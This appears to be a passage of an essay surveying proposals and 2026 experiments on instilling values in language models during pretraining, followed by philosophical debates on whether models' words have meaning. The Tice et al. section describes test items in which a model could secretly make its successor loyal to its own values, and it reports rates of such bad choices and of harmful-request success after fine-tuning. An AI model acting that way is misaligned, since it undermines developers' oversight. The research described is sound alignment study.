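This is roughly what Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose. They object that developers first give a model its abilities and only then try to give it values, which other people can fairly easily undo. They would rewrite the pretraining text so that values arrive along with everything else. They suggest five elements:

- A first-person perspective. Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would get "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", followed by the opening of the novel. The same "I" would run through all the training text.
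- Lived experience. The text would present facts as things that happened to this "I". A kind grandfather might explain forestry to it, for example, and teach it something about looking after land along the way.
- Social interaction. The "I" would be a student, friend or relative in scripted conversations, and would not just observe other people's.
- Scaffolded order. The material would go from simple to complex, so that definitions of honesty came well before dilemmas in journalism or medicine.
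- Early commitment to values. All of this would reflect a chosen set of values from the first token onwards.

Aydin and colleagues hope that the "I" will tie the model's knowledge and values together, making it hard to use one against the other. Existing models would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues think these models' values are superficial, but argue that this need not matter, because nobody would be trying to subvert the models during the rewriting. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

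A made-up story about a grandfather is not lived experience, since nobody went through it. Training on the story changes the model, but so does training on any other text. Telling the story in the first person may not make the model treat it as its own past, either. Ordinary pretraining text already contains a vast number of diaries and memoirs, and a model that learns to predict them does not come to regard the diarists' lives as its own. Writing "I" more often will help only if training connects that "I" with what the model later says and does.

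Drechsler and Plump worry instead that if values reach a model only through stories, nobody can inspect the model to check which values it learned. In their variant, Formal Raising, people also write selected values as explicit rules that a program can check. Each rule has a priority. To compare two possible actions, the program starts with the highest-priority rules and prefers the action that breaks fewer rules at the first level where the two differ. If an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth breaks the rule about protecting life, which has priority 100, and lying breaks the rule about truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore prefers the lie, although nobody wrote an exception for attackers. If the actions do not differ at any level, the program reports that the rules do not decide between them. A teacher could use such cases to decide what to cover next.

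Some rules are hard, which means that an action that breaks one ranks below any action that does not. In the example table, the rule against discrimination is hard and the rule about protecting life is not, so a machine that could save someone only by discriminating would have to let them die. Drechsler and Plump do not present their table as the correct ethics. An advantage of the table is that a reader can find such a result and object to it, which nobody could do with a billion rewritten stories. But they wrote a small demonstration program and did not train a model, and the program depends on something else to determine whether an action is manipulative or dangerous, which is most of what an upbringing would have to teach.

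### Stories about AIs

Several experiments from 2026 test parts of these ideas. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves better if its pretraining text contains stories of well-behaved AIs. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of added documents written by other language models. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction, each described an AI in a difficult situation and what it chose to do.

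The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

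| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples made much more difference than removing the bad ones did. The documents were not addressed to the model, and nothing they described had happened to it. The test identified it as an AI assistant, and it evidently used what it had read about AIs to infer what an AI assistant would do. So a system can take values from text through the role it is playing, without an "I" or a childhood.

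The difference lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away in a model that has learned to represent it clearly. If so, keeping examples of bad behaviour out of the training data has disadvantages.

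These models are small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues also did not use the kind of reinforcement learning that now makes up much of post-training.

### First-person reflections from the start

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closer to model raising, and three of the people who proposed model raising took part. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. A language model wrote the reflections, which comment on the document by the standards of a written constitution. Each reflection followed a marker that would later introduce the assistant's answers in conversation. The model being trained therefore learned what the world is like from the documents and what the assistant was supposed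 to think of it from the reflections.

One experiment compared models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another on the same reflections only in the final stage. The early model followed the constitution better. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, its rate of risky choices was also about 19 percentage points lower. The difference was only about 4 points in smaller models with less training, so the advantage of starting early may grow with scale, though two sizes are limited evidence. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones against attempts to trick the models into helping with something harmful.

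Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early. After post-training, their model that saw good examples throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, while one that saw them only in an extra stage at the end chose badly 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as many added tokens. The two studies' results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs facing dilemmas like those in the test, whereas the reflections in the other study commented on ordinary web pages. Perhaps a model can learn what to do in a certain type of situation quite late but needs longer to acquire a general outlook. That is only a guess, but training models on each group's documents at both stages could test it.

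Training also had to connect the reflections to the assistant. In ordinary post-training, the model learned from the original answers in existing data sets. In the version designed for this experiment, it learned from answers that a model had rewritten in the same character as the reflections. The early model made noticeably better choices in the dilemmas only with the rewritten answers. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding. Without it, the model still learns the character, as it might from a memoir, but does not answer as that character.

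Binding can carry over material that the post-training examples don't contain. In one test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The early model still cited those articles about a fifth as often as it did after full post-training, while a model without reflections never cited them. The early model must have learned them in pretraining.

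This experiment tested two of the five elements, the first person and early commitment. The reflections were comments on documents and included no grandfather or school friends, and the documents came in no particular order. The BabyLM Challenge of 2023 provides some evidence about order. Teams trained models on about as much language as a child encounters, and many tried arranging the text from easy to hard, mostly without success. But they were trying to improve the models' language, and order might matter more for values.

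### Whether the word "I" matters

Minder and colleagues also tried third-person reflections in smaller models. On the test of following the constitution, these did hardly better than no reflections. This seems to support Aydin and colleagues' emphasis on the first person.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained ten existing models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from someone with one belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable, unlovable or worthy. The reactions hardly ever stated the belief.

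The researchers gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. Before training, the models chose each belief's reply one time in six on average. Afterwards, they chose the reply matching the belief behind their training 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on questions about memory or the causes of events, which the training had not covered. Models trained on reactions based on a belief of being incapable were also about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had answered correctly.

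Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in different ways. In one model, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies in a conversation, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own record of its thoughts, even though these entries were in the first person. The order was the same in two other models. Wu and colleagues conclude that the shift depended on the model producing the reactions as its own replies, not on the grammatical person.

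Wu and colleagues' result is a bad sign for the simplest version of model raising, because "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" is more like a diary entry than a reply. The result is compatible with Minder and colleagues' findings, because they introduced every reflection with the same marker as the assistant's later answers, which made their first-person reflections something like replies already. The comparison is not exact, since Wu and colleagues started with finished models, which already had a way of speaking as themselves. A model at the start of pretraining has no such way of speaking, and its designers have to create one.

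### How long it lasts

A few hours of further training may erase what a model learned earlier, whereas people tend to keep some of what they learned in childhood. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a model with 8 billion parameters compassion for animals. They trained one version on about 2,500 documents, many written like institutional reports, that treated animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. They trained another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of reasoning about animals, the first version scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%.

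They then trained both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the documents' advantage had disappeared. The first comparison was not quite fair, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, but this makes it more striking that so little unrelated training removed the advantage.

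Minder and colleagues' early model did better in a similar test. Training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching made all of their models worse at following the constitution, but the early model kept its lead. Its resistance to harmful requests did not last, however. The success rate of one type of direct request rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Repeating some of the earlier training therefore seems to work, and developers who want a value to last will probably have to keep teaching it.

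These results do not separate the effect of teaching something early from the effect of teaching it more. The early model was trained on some 50 million documents containing reflections, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a few thousand documents. They also started with a model that had already been post-trained, whereas Tice and colleagues, who found lasting effects, did not.

### Whether values come with human text

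Aydin and colleagues want to add values to the training text, but some people think much of what matters is already there. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude that it is a new kind of entity but need not feel like an outsider, because people made it and the record of human civilisation shaped it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that learning to predict people does not produce a mind like theirs.

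Yudkowsky and Soares are right that prediction alone need not give a system the motives it predicts. A detective may predict a murderer's next move without wanting to kill anyone, and the network that outputs B has no liking for B. Pretraining text comes from both swindlers and honest people, and a model has to predict both. Byrnes made a related point to Viteri, that the same behaviour can have different causes. Models produce human-like text because they learned from human text, while humans produce it because they are human.

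Once post-training has turned a predictor into an assistant, its predictions about one character become its own actions. If that character is honest, the model tells the truth, including in situations that nobody trained it on. Anyone who says the model is still only predicting what an honest assistant would do should explain when its behavior would differ from that of an honest model. It might differ when the model would lose something by being honest, or when further training pushes it toward dishonesty. The evidence on further training is mixed, and there is very little on whether a model stays honest when it has something to lose, because it gives up nothing by choosing the honest option in a written dilemma.

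A value's content is distinct from its influence on behaviour. A model can learn much of the content from text, including what counts as breaking a promise, which excuses people accept and how they feel when someone lets them down. In a person, the influence comes partly from drives such as the wish for other people's company. Text describes these drives but does not supply them, so a model's training has to give its values their influence. So even if the constitution is right that the human record shaped Claude, it does not follow that Claude has the values of the people who wrote that record.

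Two of Tice and colleagues' models learned from the same human text, but one also learned from an extra 1% of text, which other language models had written to reflect the character the researchers wanted. Before post-training, the model without the extra text chose badly on 45% of the questions that had matching documents, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The model with the extra text chose badly on 9%.

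## What human text can pass on

People write to sell bicycles, complain about landlords and tell their sisters about a wedding. What they write depends on what they have seen, done and heard, so the text is a trace of their lives. A model that has to predict the text does better if it picks up the regularities that produced it, including some in the world the writers lived in.

### What prediction can recover

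Most readers expect the sentence "As a joke she slipped two ice cubes into his coat pocket, and an hour later the lining was" to end with "wet". A model that has learned only which words tend to follow "the lining was" might give "wet" a probability of 0.02, since writers more often call a lining silk or torn. A model that has also learned that ice melts in a warm pocket and that water soaks into cloth might give it 0.6. If the missing word is "wet", the logarithmic penalty with these invented numbers is 3.9 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

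A model that has learned one regularity about melting can do better on that sentence and on similar ones about snowmen, butter and ice lollies. Memorising would not help, because probably nobody has written that sentence before. Training therefore favours such regularities, even though nobody has listed them.

However, patterns in what people write can differ from patterns in the world. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) mentions four-legged dogs as an example. People rarely write that a dog has four legs, but a three-legged dog is worth mentioning. A model that only counted phrases would be wrong about how many legs dogs usually have, but it could get this right if it also used the way writers describe the missing leg, which is usually as a misfortune.

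Quite a lot about the world seems to be recoverable from text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a study in which researchers used the internal states of several language models to estimate the coordinates of cities and tell whether two countries shared a border. They did both better than chance, and larger models gave better results. Some web pages list coordinates, but people also mention neighbouring towns together when they write about trains, floods and football. Word order carries some information too, since people tell most stories in the order the events happened, as Caesar did in "I came, I saw, I conquered."

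### What the writer's body did

A model trained to predict text can learn only what made a difference to what people wrote. Someone following written instructions for whistling purses their lips, rests their tongue behind their lower teeth, blows gently and adjusts until a note comes out. Most of the skill is in the adjusting. People learn how far to tighten their lips by listening to the result, and few could write down the amount. A model can learn to write excellent instructions for whistling, and can even predict the beginner's complaint that only air comes out. But hardly any of the training text depends on the exact tension in anyone's lips, so knowing that tension would hardly ever have improved the model's predictions.

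With other skills, the skilled person produces a text, such as a sonnet, a computer program or a letter to a landlord. The training text contains an enormous number of these, but it usually lacks the drafts. A published proof, for example, leaves out the three weeks its author spent on an idea that failed. Reinforcement learning can make up for some of this by letting the model make its own attempts.

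*Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) treats next-token prediction as a form of imitation. It uses the psychologist Michael Tomasello's distinction between emulation, in which a child reproduces what an adult did, and true imitation, in which the child also works out what the adult was trying to do. The paper suggests that language models may only emulate, which might explain why they need so much data. GPT-3 (2020) was trained on over 200 billion tokens, about 2,000 times as many as an average twelve-year-old has encountered. This comparison somewhat understates the child's data, because it leaves out everything the child saw and touched.

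Hillier and colleagues also describe an experiment in which artificial agents learned to find their way by following an expert. Agents that only copied the expert did well while it was present and badly once it was gone. The researchers then built an agent that could manage alone by giving it a memory and a tendency to attend to the expert, varying its surroundings, and sometimes removing the expert during training. Whether an agent keeps a copied skill without the expert therefore depends partly on how designers set up its training.

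To show how much text leaves out, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records a person's every perception and movement from birth. They expect that a network trained to predict millions of these recordings, which would include the signals that control the whistler's lips, would learn much more about the world than a language model does. But they regard this as a difference of degree, because both systems learn from records of other people's dealings with the world rather than from their own.

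### The octopus

A model could pick up all this information and still not mean anything by its words. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text does not even learn what words mean. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. By meaning they mean the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is whatever the speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression is recovering that intent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

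1. Meaning connects linguistic form with something outside language.
2. Nobody can learn such a connection from one side of it alone.
3. A system trained only to predict text has access only to form.
4. So such a system cannot learn meaning.
5. Speakers keep finding new things to talk about, and responding well to them requires meaning.
6. So such a system will eventually give itself away.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a story to illustrate the limits of learning from text alone. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never been on the islands, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can manage small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut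 catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar things. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a stick is.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the output was "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model will produce sensible advice, most of it not involving the sticks. This improvement is not clean evidence against line 6, because Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn only from form. Developers now also train models on people's judgements of their answers, and often on pictures, so a finished assistant falls outside the argument, which is about pretraining on text.

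Line 3 is harder to defend than it looks, even for pretraining. Bender and Koller consider a model trained on a large collection of Java programs, and argue that it would not learn what the programs do. They admit that the collection contains tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input, but they reply that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Developers don't build a test-recogniser into a language model, yet current models can often work out what a short program will print. Bender and Koller define a program's meaning as a relation between inputs and outputs, and people can write both of these down. Their argument is much stronger for a word like "coconut", because it refers to a physical object that can't itself be put into text.

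A model may be able to learn about intentions from text. Listeners can't directly observe what a speaker wants. Children have to infer it from what people say and do, and text contains a good deal of the same kind of evidence. For example, if someone asks for a rope and gets a ribbon, a model that had inferred what the person wanted could predict that they would complain.

Bender and Koller also cite studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies learning English learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. Bender and Koller conclude that children do not learn meaning from form alone and that nobody should expect machines to. But television shows pictures along with the words, so the Dutch children had both form and some of what it referred to. The Mandarin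 study tested sounds, which are form, and language models learn form very well from passive exposure. The studies show that children need company to learn a language, but this does not establish that a system without company can learn form but not meaning.

### A chain of names

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask only whether language models use words that have meaning, which is a separate question from whether they learn what those words mean. They start with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

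Luke's message would be about Peano, and false, even if he had never heard of Peano until he read that one mistaken sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano would then be true of Gödel, so if beliefs determined whom he was talking about, his message would be about Gödel and true. Mandelkern and Linzen explain why it refers to Peano by the history of the name. Luke got it from someone who got it from someone else, and the chain leads back to Peano. This view, that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, is called externalism. It also underlies the claim that Swampman's words refer to nothing.

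A language model's words, unlike Swampman's, have a history. A model might learn "Peano" from the same sentence Luke read. The octopus argument treats the training text as mere shapes, which don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these shapes have a history, which can determine what they refer to even if the model knows nothing about it. Luke, for example, refers to Peano even though he is wrong about the word's history.

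In their view, everything then depends on whether the model belongs to the community of people who use the word. They think its ordinary-looking conversation counts in favour of membership, but they leave the question open. They add that a word in the model's output could refer to something even if the model itself does not refer to anything.

### Whether the speaker has to intend it

Saul Kripke, whose book *Naming and Necessity* made the idea of such chains famous, added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the people they learned it from. Without this condition, a person who named a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because they liked the sound would be referring to the emperor when they called the animal.

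Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish several versions of this requirement. If a speaker had to intend to refer to whatever fitted their beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel. If they had to think explicitly about what their community uses the word for, small children could not refer to anything. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to go along with other people's usage. Mandelkern and Linzen do not know whether language models meet this version, though Luke clearly does and ants clearly do not.

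*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but holds that reference still requires an intention. It argues that someone can intend to refer to a thing without knowing anything about it, so reference may require an intention even though it requires little knowledge. The argument seems right. The ants lack both a history and an intention, while Luke has both, so comparing them cannot show which one matters.

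A model's behaviour gives some evidence that it intends to use names as other people do. Suppose a model writes that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem, and a user replies that Gödel did. The model will normally retract its claim about Peano rather than explain that "Peano" was its name for whoever proved the theorem. A person who intended to follow common usage would do the same. A sceptic can reply that the model has merely learned how people respond to corrections, but then the disagreement is about what an intention is. Models have something close to an intention if it is a disposition to use words in certain ways and accept certain corrections, but the Peano example can't settle the question if an intention requires consciousness.

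Internalists, who think that what someone means depends on what is in their head, reply instead that Luke is ignorant of Peano but knows what a person is and what it is to prove something. His community fills this one gap in his otherwise normal understanding. A model trained only on text would have such a gap behind every word for a thing, and internalists doubt that a community can fill all of them at once. Davidson, who was not an internalist, also thought that a language as a whole had to rest on some direct connections with things.

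Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages directly from his brain. He gradually learns to use it, and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy can refer to things outside. But he has a human brain, he evidently wants something, and other people have been answering him all along. None of this is true of a language model in pretraining, so an internalist can agree that Izzy refers to things outside and still deny that the model does.

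But internalism can also count in models' favor. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Models clearly capture many of these relations, so on this view they can use words meaningfully without ever having encountered the things those words refer to.

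The usual objection is that the same relations can fit more than one set of things. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout the language. Left would still be the opposite of right, and turning left twice would still leave a person facing backwards. Reading that most people write with their right hand helps only a reader who can tell which hand that is. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that something besides the relations must connect at least some of the words to the world.

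### A library or a librarian

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of meaning derivative, because it comes from what the biographer wrote. The copy would still be about Shakespeare even if nobody had meant to make it, for example if a loose page had blown into a faulty machine.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others regard language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. An obvious problem with it is that language models, unlike libraries, write new sentences.

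Lederman and Mahowald compare some simple machines to work out when new text can inherit meaning from human text. One machine picks single words at random from a pile of human text. Each word still refers, as a photocopied word would, but the string as a whole means nothing, even if by luck it reads "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Another machine takes a human sentence and replaces the name in it with a different one. If the result is "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning because the machine has preserved the structure of the original. Preserving grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the machine must also be sensitive to whether its source text is intelligible. Language models seem to meet this condition, since they learn from intelligible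 text and produce intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if they learned from gibberish.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, helped to run the Reign of Terror and was executed. This is evidently Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name could not have got its reference from the training text. They also imagined a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it, so that both the names and the things named would be new. They assumed that models could do this reliably, without testing it.

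A defender of the library view has to find the reference in some human being's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who judged the model's answers in post-training. But models without that training would probably manage the task well enough too.
- The model's creators, who may have intended its words to have meanings, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to be temperatures. But if another team had built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, its words would not seem to mean any less.
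- The user who wrote the request. But the request could have come about by chance, from a program that generates random prompts.
- The reader, whom they consider the most promising. But a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand just as easily, and it means nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald say it would be simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, as a librarian might. According to interpretationism, which Dennett and Davidson both defended in some form, a system has beliefs and intentions if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should become somewhat more confident that language models have intentions, though they do not claim that the view is true.

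The library view can probably account for the new name. Suppose a faulty word processor replaced "Robespierre" with "Marion Starlight" throughout a biography. The sentences would still be about Robespierre, even though the word processor intended nothing. But the altered biography could not answer a question its author had not considered, such as what Marion Starlight would have thought of Napoleon. GPT-4 could try, and would keep using the name for the same man. This continued use, rather than the invention of the name, is the best evidence that GPT-4 is like a librarian.

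Whether the model is a library or a librarian matters to the inheritance reply because it affects what inherits human meaning. If the model is a library, only the text it produces inherits that meaning, whereas if it is a librarian, the model itself can mean something.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of the model's internal states are about the world, regardless of how a reader interprets its output. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantic theories, which explain meaning by biological function. For a state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

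They think text can satisfy the first condition because the world has shaped it, though indirectly. An indirect connection can be enough for people too. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can think about it because others have told them about it.

The second condition is harder to meet because pretraining selects states for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to meet it. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia, because people write about Sydney more. A rater who has checked an atlas prefers "Canberra". Training then strengthens whatever internal states led to "Canberra", and does so because they carried correct information about Australia. From then on, their function is to track which city is the capital, and if they lead to "Sydney", the model has made an error about the world rather than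 merely chosen an unlikely word.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone might be enough in some fields. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, and these states affect which moves it predicts. They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Attaching a language model to a robot does not help if the model only translates commands and none of its states were selected for guiding the robot's actions.

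Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the grounding problem remains unsolved. One objection to the idea that fine-tuning solves it is that raters reward what they believe, even when it is false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that pretrained states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If every rater thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would select the states that led to "Sydney".

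That is true, but schoolchildren are in a similar position. A pupil whose teacher rewards the wrong date for a battle ends up with a false belief about the battle, and it would be strange to call this a true belief about the teacher. The objection also depends on who does the scoring. When a program checks whether the model's code runs, nobody's opinion of the code affects the score. The objection therefore has some force for Australian geography but little for programming, although programming connects a model mostly with the inside of a computer.

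Meaning may not pass intact from people to machines. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might be about the world even if only some of them match human concepts, because what was useful for prediction and reward may differ from what was useful to people.

### A ban on outside help

Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese. In 2005, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed the attempts to solve the problem and proposed a strict test for them, the zero semantic commitment condition. The system may not have any meanings built in, and no one may supply them from outside. It may have abilities such as perceiving and computing, but it has to develop meanings from these by itself. Taddeo and Floridi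 found that none of the proposals they reviewed met the condition.

A human child might not meet this condition either. If babies are born with a basic grasp of objects and agents, as some psychologists think, they may already break the rule against built-in meanings. Children also get meanings from outside, as when a father who knows the word "dog" points at a spaniel and says it.

A defender of the rule against supplying meanings could say that a father who points at an animal and names it gives his child only an occasion to learn. The child still has to work out that the word refers to the animal and not to its tail or the act of pointing. This defence is reasonable, but it applies to language models too. A rater who prefers the answer "Canberra" does not give the model the meaning of "capital". Bender and Koller argue that text gives a learner only form, and if they are right, training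 on text cannot break the rule either.

The condition makes more sense in an inquiry into how meaning first arose, where it would be circular to answer that somebody passed it on. But finding out whether a given child or machine has meaning doesn't require forbidding help. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw much the same distinction. They say the grounding problem is whether a model's states have meaning of their own, and that a model can depend on people for how it got those states.

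Floridi returned to the problem with co-authors in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which claims that language models circumvent it rather than solve it. A supporter of the inheritance reply could accept that description, since someone who inherits a fortune can live on it without having solved the problem of earning a living. But it matters whether the heir controls the money or has to ask a trustee for each payment. If a model's words mean something only when a person reads them, the model is like the heir who depends on a trustee. If training has given its own states the function of tracking things, it is closer to the heir who controls the money.

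The accounts differ most about meaning. Several of them say little about skill, and there the table gives what seems to follow from them.

| Account | Information | Skill | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, on training with text alone | Patterns of wording that partly reflect meaning | Small talk, but nothing that requires matching words to things | None |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Possibly, but reference needs very little | Connecting words with other words | Words refer, if the model belongs to the community that uses them |
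| Lederman and Mahowald, if the model is a library | Yes, as a library passes it on | Producing new intelligible text | The text has it, because human writers did |
| Lederman and Mahowald, if the model is a librarian | Yes | Naming new things as well | The model can mean something itself |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, but less than a recording of the senses would hold | Whatever training selects for | Some internal states have it, perhaps with unfamiliar contents |
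| Taddeo and Floridi | Data, but no ready-made interpretations | Abilities that presuppose no meanings | Meaning supplied from outside does not solve the problem |

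## Tests of knowing what one has not experienced

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a screen, also in black and white, she has learned every physical fact about colour, including how light affects the eye, how the brain responds and why people say that the sky is blue. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would then learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

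The philosopher David Lewis agreed that Mary gains something when she leaves the room, but he thought she gains abilities rather than a fact. She can now recognise red by looking, imagine it and remember it, and no lecture could have taught her to do this. Lewis did not think that seeing red was strictly necessary, because a surgeon might in principle make the same change to her brain, much as lightning did for Swampman. In practice, though, people gain these abilities only through experience.

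In her room, Mary inherits everything she knows about colour from people who have seen it, so both accounts have implications for anyone who learns from testimony. Jackson's is hard to test because he held at the time that the conscious side of experience has no effect on the physical world. If so, the fact Mary lacks could never change anything she says. (He later gave up the argument.) Lewis's account can be tested. If someone took away Mary's instruments and showed her a red card and a green one, she should be unable to say which was which. But she would do very well in a written exam on colour, because she could work out how other people would answer.

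So neither philosopher expects Mary to fail a written test. Real learners may fail one, because the testimony they get is much less complete than hers. When that happens, the most likely explanation is that the testimony left something out or that the learner did not put it together, since Mary would have answered correctly without ever having seen colour.

### Passing in conversation

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in the language of a practice. Their boldest claim is that a person with enough of it, but no experience of the practice itself, would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. To test this, they adapted Turing's imitation game. A judge who belongs to a group types questions to two hidden people, a fellow member who answers naturally and an outsider who pretends to be a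 member. If the judge can only guess which is which, the outsider can evidently talk like a member.

In the first experiments, colour-blind people tried to pass as people with normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch tried to pass as people who can name a note on hearing it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that judges could not tell genuine members of a group from pretenders who were well socialised in its language, but could pick out pretenders who were not. Colour-blind people passed because they grow up surrounded by talk about colour. People without perfect pitch seldom hear those who have it discuss it, and they were easier to catch.

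Collins and Evans did not really believe their boldest claim, so they ran the game with blind people to find out where the claim failed. The blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood, and the sighted judges could ask only about adult life. The claim held up, and sighted judges found it very hard to spot blind pretenders, whereas blind judges caught sighted people pretending to be blind fairly easily. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, explains that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, but most sighted people rarely hear blind people talk about being blind.

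In an exchange printed in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016), a judge asked how accurately a person can see whether a tennis ball has landed in or out. A blind participant pretending to be sighted answered that players are not usually level with the line, and that even a line judge could not detect a miss of one millimetre because the distance is so small. This answer is better than many sighted people would give, but the participant could have worked it out from knowing where players stand and how small a millimetre feels. It shows how much a person can infer about sight without being able to see.

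The sociologists Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima object that the game may measure the judge's ability more than the pretender's. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly think the colour-blind read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can use this mistake to trap a pretender. A judge with normal vision has no such knowledge of colour-blind people and may not think of a revealing question. Collins and Evans reply that the pretender still has to produce plausible answers. That is true, but a poor judge's questions may be easy to answer plausibly, so passing against one is weak evidence.

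Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, removed this problem by asking every participant the same question. Eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth, though most had a little residual vision. Other people then read the descriptions one at a time and judged whether each was genuine.

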